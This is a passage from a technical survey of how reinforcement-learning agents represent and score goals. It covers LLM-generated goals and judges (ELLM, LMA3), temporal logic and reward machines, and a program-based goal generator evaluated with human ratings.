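Later researchers kept parts of ELLM. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) used a version of ELLM's similarity reward for comparison, and reduced the reward each time a caption recurred in an episode. This reduction was necessary for good performance, as ELLM's novelty filter had been. *DSADF* (2025) followed ELLM in pretraining its agent for Crafter. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*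 (2025), the LLM that writes each new goal receives the history of earlier states and goals, which ELLM's prompt didn't include.

### One cooking episode in LMA3

In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) avoided captioners by choosing a text-based world. Their agent, LMA3, acts in CookingWorld, a simulated kitchen with seven ingredients, including potatoes, apples and parsley. Each episode has 25 steps, and at each step the agent chooses from 30 to 50 possible actions. The same LLM, an early version of ChatGPT, generates goals, describes what the agent did, and judges whether it succeeded.

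Before an episode late in training, the *goal generator* receives a log of the previous episode and a list of up to 60 goals the agent has already achieved. It combines two to four of these into a more ambitious goal. In one case, it proposed serving a fried yellow potato and a roasted red apple on a dining chair. It broke this goal into frying the potato, cooking the apple in the oven, and placing both on the chair.

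The agent looks up the actions that previously achieved each subgoal and performs them one after another. For example, it might fry the potato by step 4 and roast the apple by step 8. The agent sometimes cuts its plan short to explore, and in this example it stops at step 10, after putting only the apple on the chair. It spends the remaining steps on random actions, favouring those it has rarely tried, and happens to put the potato in the fridge at step 15.

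The *relabeller* now receives the log and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, intended or not. It might list "cook two ingredients" (step 8) and "refrigerate a fried potato" (step 15). This is the same relabelling as in hindsight experience replay, but an LLM describes the attempt instead of the simulated partner used in IMAGINE.

Finally, the *judge* checks the log against the original goal, its subgoals and the relabeller's descriptions. It should reject the meal and accept "refrigerate a fried potato". The agent then stores its actions up to step 15 under that description, unless it has already stored a shorter sequence. In a later episode, the goal generator can use this goal as one part of a larger one.

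The step numbers determine which actions the agent stores. One worked example in the relabeller's prompt wrongly marks a potato as cut at step 84, when the player had only picked it up. The cut came at step 85, so an agent that stored its actions up to step 84 would never cut the potato.

LMA3's policy is therefore a table of memorised action sequences, and it works only because every episode starts with an identical kitchen. Colas and colleagues chose this simple method to limit calls to the LLM. Even so, each run of 10,000 episodes cost about $240.

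### Measuring the variety of LMA3's goals

The agent discovered about 9,000 differently worded goals in 10,000 episodes. This overstates the variety, because "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" count as two. Colas and colleagues therefore also grouped goals by the stem of their first word, which is usually the verb, and calculated Hill numbers, a measure that ecologists use for the diversity of species:

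D^q = (Σ_s p_s^q)^(1/(1−q))

Here p_s is the share of goals with stem s, and q determines how much common stems count. With q = 0, the formula gives the number of stems. As q approaches 1, it gives the exponential of the entropy, which can be read as the effective number of stems. If four stems each account for a quarter of the goals, the effective number is 4. If one accounts for 70% and the other three for 10% each, it is about 2.6. To count stems that had many goals each, the researchers also adapted the h-index, which measures both how many papers a scientist has written and how often others cite them.

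They then removed parts of the system to find where the variety came from. Replacing plain examples in the relabeller's prompt, such as "roast a white onion", with more imaginative ones, such as "use the oven for the second time", lastingly increased the variety of goals and produced more goals that combined several actions. Variety fell sharply when the researchers stopped asking the LLM to reason before answering. The goal generator added only a little variety, and nearly all its complex goals were recipes. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the kitchen setting, which offers little to do besides cook.

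The researchers wrote 69 ordinary goals, such as slicing a potato or opening the fridge, and used an exact checker to search each agent's stored actions for ways to achieve them. The full system and its reduced versions had each found ways to achieve at least 96% of these goals on average. IMAGINE's word-swapping would have added only nonsense to the 69 goals, such as "open the parsley".

### How often LMA3's judge was wrong

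Davidson and colleagues' word "short" describes ELLM's goals better than LMA3's, since most of ELLM's goals in Crafter are a verb and a noun. LMA3's judge receives a log of the whole episode, so it can check a goal such as taking an onion to the counter after opening and closing the dishwasher. But the agent can learn only from the judge's verdicts, some of which are wrong.

Colas and colleagues compared the judge's answers with human labels for 100 episodes. The judge rejected 9% of true successes and accepted 9% of failures. These error rates do more harm when goals are difficult. If an agent attempted 100 hard goals and achieved 10, the judge would accept about 9 of those successes and about 8 of the 90 failures, so nearly half of the successes it reported would be false.

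LMA3's rule of keeping the shortest action sequence makes this worse. If the judge wrongly marks a potato as fried before the agent has used the stove, the false recipe is shorter than the real one and replaces it. The judge checks the relabeller's descriptions, but both roles use the same LLM, so they may make the same mistakes.

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) reduces this risk by having a second, independently trained model check each new description. The system applies the same kind of relabelling to agents that use websites and software tools. For example, an agent may compare seven suppliers and choose one slightly over the price limit. It has failed at its task, but its comparison is a good demonstration for a different request. On a set of website tasks, people judged 94.1% of the new descriptions correct when the system used one model and 97.1% when it used two. Adding the relabelled failures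 to the training data raised success rates by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points over training on successes alone.

### Do stronger models solve the problem?

ELLM and LMA3 used LLMs that are now badly out of date, so better models might remove much of the limit. Newer models already make captions less necessary. *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025) still converted Crafter's images into text for its agent, but LLM judges can now work directly from images. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, gave judges screenshots from agents using phone apps. Adding a written description of the screen made little difference to a simple judge, which they tested with two models.

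Judging success from those screenshots is harder. Wang and colleagues collected 931 attempts with human labels, and the judges' accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, depending on the model and the method. The human labellers agreed with one another 88% of the time before discussing their differences, so some cases were hard even for people. A simple prompt with a sample of screenshots did about as well as more elaborate methods, or better. Some judges accepted half-finished tasks or ignored a condition, such as "nearest" when asked to find the nearest car park. Others relied too heavily on the last screenshot and missed an earlier success.

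These errors affect what an agent learns. Wang and colleagues trained the same phone agent separately with four sources of reward. It reached a success rate of 54.6% with a hand-written checker, and 45.4%, 42.6% and 39.9% with three LLM judges. The comparison favours the checker, because the researchers also used it to score the final agents. But among the LLM judges, the most accurate one produced the best agent.

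Hand-written rules are also flawed, because they miss successes their writers didn't foresee. For *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled 1,302 attempts at tasks on websites. Of the attempts that the official rules marked as successes, 84% were real successes, but the rules identified only 56% of all the real successes. The best LLM judge identified 83%, but about three in ten of the attempts it marked as successes were failures. For an agent that learns from its reported successes, false successes are probably more harmful than missed ones.

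Two more recent results differ on how much stronger models help. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 as a judge on 941 decisions about agents' work, and the model's decisions matched people's 96% of the time. Two runs of the judge differed from each other about as often as either differed from the people. In *iOSWorld* (2026), larger judges matched people's decisions no better than smaller ones. The judge there made no errors about whether an agent had tapped or swiped, but was wrong 13% to 16% of the time on questions of meaning, such as whether the agent had summarised something correctly.

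The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but in both tests the judge worked from a list of criteria. An agent that has just invented a goal has no such list. It could ask an LLM to write one, but any mistake in the list would carry over into the reward. Stronger models have made judges much more useful, but the limit remains, especially for goals whose success is open to interpretation.

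### The five test goals in ELLM and LMA3

Both systems can express all five test goals, but ELLM can reward almost none of them because it scores one action at a time. In the bin game, its novelty filter would also stop rewarding throws after the first success. LMA3's judge could count the throws in a log of the whole game, but it outputs only yes or no, so it can't award points. For the same reason, it can check whether a tower has eight blocks but can't give a higher score for a ninth. It could judge the throw from the rug if the log recorded where the player stood and what broke at each step, although some LLM judges miss extra conditions like these. For Gareth Wild's project, LMA3's store of achieved goals would serve as a partial record of the spaces he had used. But the goal generator receives at most 60 entries from that store, too few for 211 spaces, and the judge receives only the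 current episode. An LLM judge has its clearest advantage over the earlier representations when the goal is to do well in school. Given a pupil's record, it could assess the pupil reasonably without a formula and might detect that the pupil had taken only easy courses. However, its standard would be hidden inside the model and could change with the wording of the prompt.

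## Goals that unfold over time: temporal logic and reward machines

LMA3's judge could check the whole attempt, not just its final state, but it made mistakes, and nobody could inspect the criteria it applied. A goal written in temporal logic has an exact meaning, and a short program can check whether the agent has met it. Temporal logic suits goals such as "stay on the rug until the block lands", which can't be judged from the final state alone.

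### "Eventually", "always" and "until"

The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed *linear temporal logic* (LTL) in 1977 for reasoning about programs. It adds *temporal operators*, symbols that say when a condition must hold, to predicates such as "the player is on the rug". An LTL formula is true or false of a whole sequence of states. Three operators do most of the work:

- *Eventually* (F): "F landed" is true if the block lands at some step.
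- *Always* (G): "G not broken" is true if nothing is broken at any step.
- *Until* (U): "rug U landed" is true if the block lands at some step and the player is on the rug at every step before that.

Suppose the block leaves the player's hand at step 1 and lands at step 4. The formula "rug U landed" is true if the player is on the rug at steps 1, 2 and 3. It is false if the player is off the rug at step 2, even if step 4 looks the same in both cases.

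Formulas can also contain other formulas. *General agents contain world models* (2025), which uses LTL to define goals, gives the example of a cleaning robot that must eventually go to the kitchen and turn on the dishwasher at the next step. The formula is F(kitchen and X dishwasher on), which puts a fourth operator, *next* (X), inside *eventually* (F).

### Why penalties don't carry over

Penalising bad states in an ordinary reward function can fail to produce the same behaviour when the environment changes, as Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) show in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*.

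In one example, an agent should reach a goal without bumping into anything, and it has two routes. Route A always involves one bump before the agent reaches the goal. On Route B, the agent slips with probability p and gets stuck against an obstacle forever, but otherwise it reaches the goal without a bump. Route A never satisfies the task, so Route B is better for any p below 1.

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty of r at every step in which it is touching something, and each reward or penalty counts 0.8 times as much as one a step earlier. The total penalty for getting stuck is r + 0.8r + 0.64r + … = 5r, so route B has an expected penalty of 5pr, while route A has a certain penalty of r. At p = 0.1, route B's expected penalty is only 0.5r, and the agent chooses it for any r above 0.16. At p = 0.3, the expected penalty is 1.5r, so raising r makes route B look worse,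 even though it is the right choice. Only a negative r would work, and that would reward the agent for touching things.

The formula "(not bump) U goal" expresses the task for any p. One bump makes it false, and further bumps make no difference.

### Operators that expire at random

LTL can specify a goal so exactly that an agent can't learn to meet it. Suppose the goal is always to stay in a safe area. One action keeps the agent there with certainty, while another has a one in a thousand chance of moving it out at each step. An agent that keeps repeating the second action will eventually leave, so repeating that action satisfies "always safe" with probability 0, while repeating the first satisfies it with probability 1. But no fixed number of trials is enough to distinguish a perfectly safe action from one with a sufficiently small chance of moving the agent out.

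Littman and colleagues solve this with geometric LTL, or GLTL, in which every operator has a fixed chance of expiring at each step. If that chance is 0.1, the probability that an operator is still in force is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, after five steps and about 0.35 after ten. An attempt fails if "eventually" or "until" expires before the agent reaches its goal, but succeeds if "always" expires before anything has gone wrong. The slightly risky action now satisfies "always safe" about 99% of the time, so an agent loses little by mistaking it for the completely safe one.

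To use a formula, the system adds a small memory to the environment's state, such as whether a bump has happened yet. It then looks for the policy most likely to satisfy the formula before time runs out. Littman and colleagues demonstrated this on two grids of 25 squares, which grew to 98 states with the memory. The agent had to avoid blue squares until it reached a red one, then reach a green one. In the second grid, blue squares partly separated red from green. Under the best policy, the agent went around the blue squares to reach red, then straight through them to green, because the ban on blue ended once it reached red.

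The same formula works in both grids because it describes what should happen and contains no penalties that need tuning for each layout. However, someone still has to choose the chance of expiry, and a suitable value depends on how long the task takes. At 0.1 per step, a safe detour of seven steps cuts the chance of success by slightly more than half, so the agent would prefer a shortcut that fails half the time. In a larger building, where safe detours are longer, the same specification could lead the agent to take greater risks.

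### Tasks that no state-based reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved a more general limit in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. For some tasks, no reward works if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. One of their examples is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

To see why in a smaller case, suppose an agent walks through two rooms and presses a left or right button in each, and the task is to press the same side both times. The left button gives a reward of a in the first room and c in the second, and the right button gives b in the first and d in the second. The totals for matching presses, a + c and b + d, must both be higher than the totals for mismatched presses, a + d and b + c. This is impossible because both pairs of totals add up to a + b + c + d. If the state includes which button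 the agent pressed first, the reward can be 1 when the second press matches the first.

Abel and colleagues found that such tasks aren't rare. They generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some had no suitable reward. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them, which fits the problem with the two routes. Some of their counterexamples matter less than others. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that one requires the reward to distinguish two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches.

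### A reward machine for the throw from the rug

A *reward machine* supplies the missing memory with a finite-state machine that tracks events as the agent acts and gives reward along the way. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it by a finite set of machine states, a starting state, any final states, and two rules. At each step, a *labelling function* lists the propositions that are true, such as "the player is on the rug". Given this list and the current machine state, the first rule picks the next machine state and the second sets the reward.

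The throw from the rug needs three machine states:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The player holds the block while on the rug | Ready | 0 |
| Ready | The player steps off the rug or puts the block down | Waiting | 0 |
| Ready | The block leaves the player's hand and is in the air, with the player on the rug and nothing broken | Flying | 0 |
| Flying | The player steps off the rug, something breaks, or the block stops anywhere except the desk | Waiting | 0 |
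| Flying | The block stops on the desk, with the player on the rug and nothing broken | Waiting | 1 |

If none of the listed events happens, the machine stays in its current state. If a player steps off the rug during a throw, the machine returns to Waiting, and the player gets no reward when the block lands on the desk. The policy receives both the machine's state and the room's state, so it can behave differently before and after the throw, and ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can train it.

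The agent can also learn faster if the learning algorithm has access to the machine's rules. In one task from Toro Icarte and colleagues, the agent must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office. It gets no reward for reaching the office without coffee. But the algorithm can work out what reward the same movement would have earned if the agent had been carrying coffee, and train on that too. So when the agent first finds the coffee, it already has experience of getting to the office. This resembles relabelling, except that it changes the stage of the task instead of the goal.

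A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't keep an unlimited count. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that no reward machine can express a reward that depends on how many times the agent has visited a place. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) extends reward machines with counters.

### Training one network to follow many formulas

To pursue many temporal goals, an agent needs a goal-conditioned policy that can handle formulas it has never practised. *In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This* (León, Shanahan and Belardinelli, 2021) looks for a network design that helps agents do this. Its instructions consist of "until" tasks, such as "avoid grass until you reach an axe or a sword". A hand-written program splits longer instructions into these tasks and sets the reward: 1 for reaching the target, −1 for a step that breaks the condition, and −0.05 for any other step. An agent that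 breaks the condition can still finish the task, so "avoid grass" is a strong preference rather than a strict rule.

León and colleagues begin with two rooms that differ only in the colour of a square in the bottom right corner. "Go to the red square" in one room and "go to the green square" in the other call for exactly the same movements. They therefore designed a network that works out a *latent goal*, an internal summary of what the instruction means in the current scene. The network has two streams:

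1. One stream describes the scene without access to the instruction. It can't learn which objects are good or bad for a particular task, so its description has to be useful for any task.
2. The other combines the instruction with the scene to form the latent goal. It passes through a narrow layer that can carry only a little information, so the network has to get most of its knowledge of the scene from the first stream.

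The rest of the network uses both streams to choose an action.

The researchers trained agents with at least 200,000 instructions on maps 7 to 10 squares wide, then tested them with over 65,000 new instructions on maps up to 22 squares wide. In a simple world modelled on Minecraft, the new instructions involved objects the agents had never seen. In the other world, MiniGrid, the new instructions combined familiar words in new ways. For example, an agent might have to avoid orange lava after training only on instructions to reach orange things or lava. On the largest maps, the best latent-goal network scored 33% higher than the best standard network in the Minecraft-like world and 22% higher in MiniGrid. Performance dropped when the researchers widened the narrow layer or gave the first stream access to the task, which supports their explanation.

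Agents sometimes scored high without following their instructions. In separate checks in the Minecraft-like world, only two of the four standard networks handled instructions about unfamiliar objects correctly, compared with three of the four latent-goal versions. The experiments also mostly tested single "until" tasks, so they are better evidence about new objects and words than about long sequences.

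Long formulas require planning. If an agent handles one step at a time and has to visit a blue area and then a green one, it will go to the nearest blue area, even if another is closer to green. Jackermeier and Abate (2024) addressed this in *DeepLTL* by training a policy on random sequences of things to reach and avoid. When the agent receives a formula, the system converts it into a finite-state machine, lists the sequences that would satisfy it, and estimates which one the policy is most likely to complete quickly. If the agent has to reach green or yellow without touching blue, it can choose yellow when the way to green is riskier.

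Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL on 16 complex formulas it had never trained on, in three simple simulated worlds. Its average success rate per formula ranged from 86% to 100%, compared with 7% to 100% for one earlier method and 0% to 100% for another. DeepLTL also usually needed fewer steps. On the first formula, it took about 10 steps on average, while the other two took 15 and 29. It can also pursue goals with no end, such as visiting blue and green again and again.

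### Language models as authors of formulas

More recent research has tried to reduce the work people do by hand. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), an LLM uses a task description and a picture of the environment to write a reward machine, the labelling code, and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up the blue key". A second LLM critiques the draft, and a person can also correct it. The agent receives the current instruction as a list of numbers. Similar instructions have similar lists, so the agent can reuse what it has learned in new tasks.

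An agent in a Minecraft-like world, trained with a reward machine written by GPT-4o, consistently gathered the wood, stone and iron it needed and then mined a diamond. The same learning algorithm made little progress when rewarded only for the diamond. These machines rewarded the agent for intermediate steps, so the improvement shows the value of both breaking a task into parts and tracking their order.

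Two papers from February 2026 continue work on agents that follow unfamiliar formulas. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* is about how to represent the formula, and *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* is about how to connect its propositions to raw observations. *RM-VLM*, from November 2026, builds reward machines from task descriptions and grounds them in images.

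A robot that follows a formula correctly can still do the wrong thing if the formula mistranslates the instruction. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes LIMP, which translates instructions into LTL formulas and plans behaviour that satisfies them. The paper acknowledges that the plan's correctness depends on the translation, the objects that the system matched to the words, and its model of the robot's actions. People can inspect the formula and the matched objects before the robot moves, whereas an LLM judge's reasoning is harder to check.

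### Who sets the temporal goals

In all of these systems, people or a training procedure set the tasks. Few systems generate their own temporal goals, and the closest examples don't let the agent choose its goals. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* mentions a 2023 method by Quartey and colleagues that uses temporal logic and an LLM's representations of objects to generate extra tasks related to a given one. The agent can learn the extra tasks from the same experience.

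ATLAS, which Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, comes closer still. A teacher algorithm generates reward machines paired with grid worlds, and a student agent practises on the pairs. A typical task is "go to a ball, then go to a red square". Most random pairs are impossible, such as a task that requires opening a red door in a world with no doors. The teacher therefore favours pairs where the student's best result so far is well above its current estimate of how well it will do. Impossible pairs have no such gap, because the student has never completed them.

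The teacher also edits promising pairs by adding a stage to the task, replacing a condition or moving an object. If the student gets partway through a task, the teacher can turn the point it reached into the goal of an easier task or the start of a new one. On a large random sample of problems, students trained on random pairs solved almost none, while students with a teacher did far better. One version began with one-step tasks and a single object in a single room. It reached strong results through edits alone, so the harder tasks didn't have to come from a varied starting set.

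If the teacher counts as part of the agent, ATLAS is autotelic in the same loose sense as XLand. But it builds every task from a fixed vocabulary of propositions about being in front of an object, carrying one, or having one object next to another. ATLAS can combine these into sequences that no person wrote, but it can't create a goal about breaking something or landing softly.

What Davidson and colleagues call "limited temporally-aware mechanisms" are limited because designers choose the propositions and usually the tasks, and because a formula can only be true or false. The true-or-false limit doesn't apply to reward machines, which can award any number of points. The temporal operators themselves can't be the problem, since Davidson and colleagues' own programs use similar ones and their interpreter draws on reward machines.

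### The five test goals as formulas and reward machines

The throw from the rug is the best fit, since both a formula and a reward machine can check what happens while the block is in the air. For the bin game, a formula can require a ball to land in the bin but can't award points. A reward machine can give one point per successful throw and return to its starting state, so the total reward is the score and the machine doesn't need to count successes. It could also deduct a point for every five throws by cycling through five states. For the tower, "eventually eight levels" gives no credit for a ninth. A reward machine could give a point whenever the tower beats its previous record, even if the tower later fell, but it would need a proposition for each height. Gareth Wild's project has a simple formula, which joins 211 statements of the form "eventually parked in this space". But a single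 reward machine would need about 3 × 10⁶³ states, one for each combination of spaces he might already have used. It would also have to keep its state from one shopping trip to the next, whereas Toro Icarte and colleagues' algorithms reset the machine at the start of every episode. For doing well in school, a formula could require a pupil always to hand in homework on time and eventually to pass every exam, but someone would still have to decide whether that counts as doing well.

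## Goals as programs that compute a score: the Goal Program Generator

Temporal formulas are only true or false, and a reward machine needs a separate state for everything it has to track. Davidson and colleagues instead propose writing a goal as a short program that reads a record of behaviour and returns a score. They call these goals *reward-producing programs* and built a system, the Goal Program Generator, that invents new ones.

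A program can be both the encoding of a goal and its goal-achievement function, because its text identifies the goal and running it scores the behaviour. IMAGINE had to learn what its sentences meant and sometimes got them wrong. A program avoids this problem because its code defines exactly what counts as success, though that definition may still fail to match what a person wanted.

### The four parts of a goal program

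Davidson and colleagues adapted their language from PDDL, an established language for describing planning problems. A program has up to four sections:

- *Setup* (optional) describes how to arrange the room. Some conditions must stay true throughout the game, such as the bin being on the bed. Others apply only at the start, such as the balls being on the desk.
- *Gameplay preferences* describe what the player should do.
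- *Terminal conditions* (optional) determine when the game ends, for example after 30 seconds.
- *Scoring* turns the number of times the player satisfied each preference into points.

Most preferences are sequences built from two operators. "Once" requires a condition to be true at a single moment, and "hold" requires it to be true at every moment until the next condition in the sequence is met. A third operator, "at-end", checks only the final state.

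In readable pseudo-code, the bin game that gives a point for each success and takes one away for every five throws looks like this:

```
PREFERENCES
  throw:   for some dodgeball b
             once  the player holds b
             hold  b is moving and the player isn't holding it
             once  b is still

  basket:  for some dodgeball b and some bin h
             once  the player holds b
             hold  b is moving and the player isn't holding it
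             once  b is still and inside h

SCORING
  count(basket) - count(throw) / 5
```

Suppose a player throws the same ball twice:

| Step | The ball is | "Throw" count | "Basket" count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the player's hand | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | In the air | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Still, in the bin | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | In the player's hand again | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | In the air | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
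| 6 | Still, on the floor | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |

The final score is 0.6, even though the bin is empty at the end. If both throws had gone in, "count" would have recorded two baskets for the one ball. The language also has a counter that credits each object only once, which would suit a participant who wanted to fill the bin. Writing the goal as a program requires choosing between these counters, a choice that English leaves open.

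The pseudo-code also shows that the language has no condition for throwing, only for holding a ball and for a ball moving while nobody holds it. A player who stands over the bin and drops the ball in therefore gets the same score as one who throws it from across the room, unless the program also specifies where the player must stand.

The researchers' interpreter runs a program by turning it into a kind of reward machine and stepping through the recorded play. Davidson and colleagues used the interpreter to check their translations, which rarely, if ever, required anything impossible. The 98 games have 249 setup and gameplay parts in total, and 226 of these matched something that at least one participant did. Of the other 23, 11 were difficult but possible, and 12 used rare conditions that the interpreter couldn't check.

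### Why not just use a reward function?

A goal program and an ordinary reward function both return a number, so it may not be obvious what the program adds. Davidson and Gureckis (2024) argue in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning* that the field's traditional view of goals is insufficient, both for people who specify goals to machines and for agents that set their own. On that view, maximising future reward can express any goal.

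*Goals in RL*, a slide presentation by Davidson and Gureckis, lists four features that a goal representation should have. It should allow abstraction, so that a goal can refer to any ball, and it should allow goals that extend over time. It should let an agent build new goals from familiar parts. It should also be *grounded*, meaning that the agent can check the goal against what it observes. Reward functions do badly at building new goals from familiar parts because they "compose mathematically, not semantically".

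Suppose one reward function gives a point for a ball in the bin and another gives a point for a block on the desk. Their sum gives an agent credit for doing either one, but doesn't express "both", "one and then the other", or "the first without the second". An engineer could write a new function for each of these, but would have to know what the original numbers stood for. In a program the conditions remain visible, so another program can reuse them and combine them differently.

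Davidson and Gureckis consider language easier to use than programs for very abstract goals, though harder to ground, and they leave open whether programs can express such goals or scale to diverse environments. An agent that receives only a program's score still learns from a single number. To benefit from the parts that programs share, its policy would need the program itself as an input, as DeepLTL's policy receives sequences derived from a formula.

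### Learning what a human game looks like

The language's grammar allows endless programs, including ones that ask for a bin inside a ball. The Goal Program Generator therefore needs a way to judge them. It describes each program g by 89 *features*, which are numbers between 0 and 1, and calculates a fitness score:

f(g) = θ · φ(g)

Here φ(g) is the list of features and θ is a list of learned weights. The generator multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results.

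Most features describe the program's text, including its length, whether it defines something it never uses, and whether its parts refer to the same objects. Five measure how closely its sequences of symbols resemble those in the human games. Two more approximate physical common sense by counting how many of the program's conditions, with the specified objects, ever came true in 382 recordings of participants exploring and playing. A condition that requires balls on the desk would probably score higher than one that requires a bed there.

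To learn the weights, Davidson and colleagues made 1,024 corrupted copies of each of the 98 human games, or 100,352 in all. A corruption deletes a random part of the program and grows a random replacement from the grammar. The result is usually grammatical but out of place. For a human game g⁺ and its K corrupted rivals g₁⁻ to g_K⁻, training minimises the loss

L = −log [ exp f(g⁺) / ( exp f(g⁺) + Σ_k exp f(g_k⁻) ) ]

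Suppose the human game scores 3 and its only two rivals score 1 and 0. The fraction is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7 + 1) = 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. If the first rival also scores 3, the fraction falls to 0.49 and the loss rises to 0.72. A rival that scores far below the human game adds almost nothing to the loss, so training concentrates on the highest-scoring rivals.

Some of those fakes may be good games. Replacing a dodgeball with a basketball probably does no harm, but the loss treats the new game as inferior because nobody in the experiment proposed it. Overall resemblance to the human programs ended up with the largest weight of any feature. The fitness function therefore measures how typical a game is, as well as whether it makes sense.

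### Searching 2,000 niches

The researchers used MAP-Elites, an existing algorithm that divides the possible programs into niches and keeps the fittest one it has found in each. A search that only maximised fitness might keep returning variants of one throwing game.

A game's niche depends on whether it has a setup section and on the types of its one to four preferences. There are ten types, one for preferences that resemble each of nine examples and one for preferences that resemble none of them. If order doesn't matter, there are 10 possible combinations of types for a game with one preference, 55 for two, 220 for three and 715 for four. That makes 1,000 combinations, each with or without a setup section, for a total of 2,000 niches.

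The search starts from random programs, not human ones, and then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a program at random from those it has kept.
2. Alter it, for example by regrowing one part or by *crossover*, which swaps parts with another program.
3. Find the new program's niche, and keep the program if the niche is empty or if it is fitter than the current occupant.

The search went through about 6.1 million altered programs. It filled 95% of the niches within the first tenth of its run and eventually filled all of them with programs that also passed a list of basic coherence checks. Of the 2,000 final games, 1,889 were fitter than the least fit human game, and exactly 1,000 were fitter than the median human game.

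The human games occupy only 47 of the 2,000 niches, partly because of how the researchers designed the grid. It has 1,430 niches for games with four preferences, but the human games average about 2.5 parts each, even counting the setup. Davidson and colleagues call a generated game *matched* if it falls in one of the 47 niches with human games, and *unmatched* if it falls in any of the other 1,953.

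One matched game gives the player 30 seconds to land dodgeballs on the top shelf. The unmatched games are often stranger. In one, the player throws dodgeballs into a bin and also puts credit cards or CDs in it, and the score is the number of balls multiplied by the number of cards and discs. In another, the player must aim golf balls at a bin but loses four points for each one that lands in it.

### What 100 people thought of the games

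Davidson and colleagues recruited 100 new participants to rate 30 human games, the 30 matched games from the same niches, and a sample of unmatched games. The raters didn't know which were which. GPT-4 turned every program into English, including the human ones, so that differences in writing style wouldn't give the answer away. The final dataset has 892 ratings, each covering seven questions on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the average answers to four of them:

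| Question | Human games | Matched games | Unmatched games |
|---|---|---|---|
| How confident are you that you understand it? | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| How fun would it be to play? | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| How creative is it? | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| How human-like is it? | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

The human and matched games showed no statistically significant difference on any of the seven questions. Raters found the unmatched games harder to understand, less fun and less human-like than either. These comparisons probably make the unmatched games look better than they are, because the researchers dropped the ten with the lowest fitness after seeing that those games scored far below everything else.

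The matched games weren't simply copies. For each pair, Davidson and colleagues found the recordings of play that satisfied some part of either game. On average, only 35% of these recordings satisfied some part of both games (median 18%).

### Were the matched games indistinguishable?

The ratings support a weaker claim than the paper's abstract, which describes the matched games as "indistinguishable from human-created games". A non-significant difference means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a sizeable one.

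On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the human games scored 0.20 higher for human-likeness than the matched games, with a standard error of 0.27 and a 95% confidence interval of about −0.34 to 0.74. Raters clearly noticed the gap between the human and unmatched games, which was 1.40. The true difference between the human and matched games could be zero or about half as large as that gap.

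When a second analysis compared games of equal fitness, the human games' advantage in human-likeness grew to 0.61, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.056). This suggests that the matched games did well partly because of their high fitness, and that people's games have some quality that the 89 features don't capture.

The ratings were also noisy, which makes a small difference hard to detect. The raters' agreement was 0.15 for human-likeness and 0.12 for fun, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Even the real human games averaged slightly below "moderately human-like", perhaps because GPT-4's rewriting had removed the participants' own writing styles. To show that two kinds of game are equivalent, the researchers would have needed to decide beforehand what size of difference was negligible, then collect enough ratings to rule out anything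 larger.

The claim covers only the 2.35% of the grid's niches where people had already created a game. The generator is good at finding new games of a familiar kind, but its unfamiliar games, which best test whether it can invent goals as people do, often combine sensible parts that don't belong together.

### Fitter games were less creative

Raters found games with higher fitness more human-like, more fun and easier to understand, but less creative, less difficult and less helpful for learning to interact with the room. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to fitness favouring the most common games. The fittest games, both human and generated, were mostly simple throwing games. Among the unmatched games alone, fitness was still linked to human-likeness but no longer significantly linked to creativity.

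An autotelic agent using the generator would practise goals in order to learn, so a measure that scores less instructive games higher would be a poor guide on its own. MAP-Elites partly corrects for this by forcing the search into every niche. Davidson and colleagues suggest adding terms such as novelty or learning progress to the fitness function.

### Removing parts of the generator

Davidson and colleagues also removed parts of the generator to see what each contributed. For each version, they counted the games whose every part came true at least once in the recordings of people playing:

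| Version | Games whose every part came true |
|---|---|
| Full generator | 75.75% |
| Without the features for coherence between parts | 61.2% |
| Without the two features for physical common sense | 29.2% |

Removing the two common-sense features was bound to cause some of the large drop in the last row's count, because they reward conditions that came true in those same recordings. The count is also a loose test of whether a game is playable, since different parts of the game could come true in different recordings.

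Removing crossover sharply lowered the games' fitness, which fits the idea that recombining parts is a good way to invent goals. Searching mattered even more, since 6.1 million programs drawn at random from the grammar filled only 251 niches, and just 11 of them passed the coherence checks.

The researchers also tested whether the fitness function had merely memorised the 98 games. They retrained it on 78 of them, and it gave the other 20 an average fitness of 36.55, almost the same as the 36.58 for the 78 it was trained on. This suggests that it had not just memorised them, though both sets of games came from the same experiment, and the researchers kept the features they had already designed for the function.

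### Working out someone's goal from their shots

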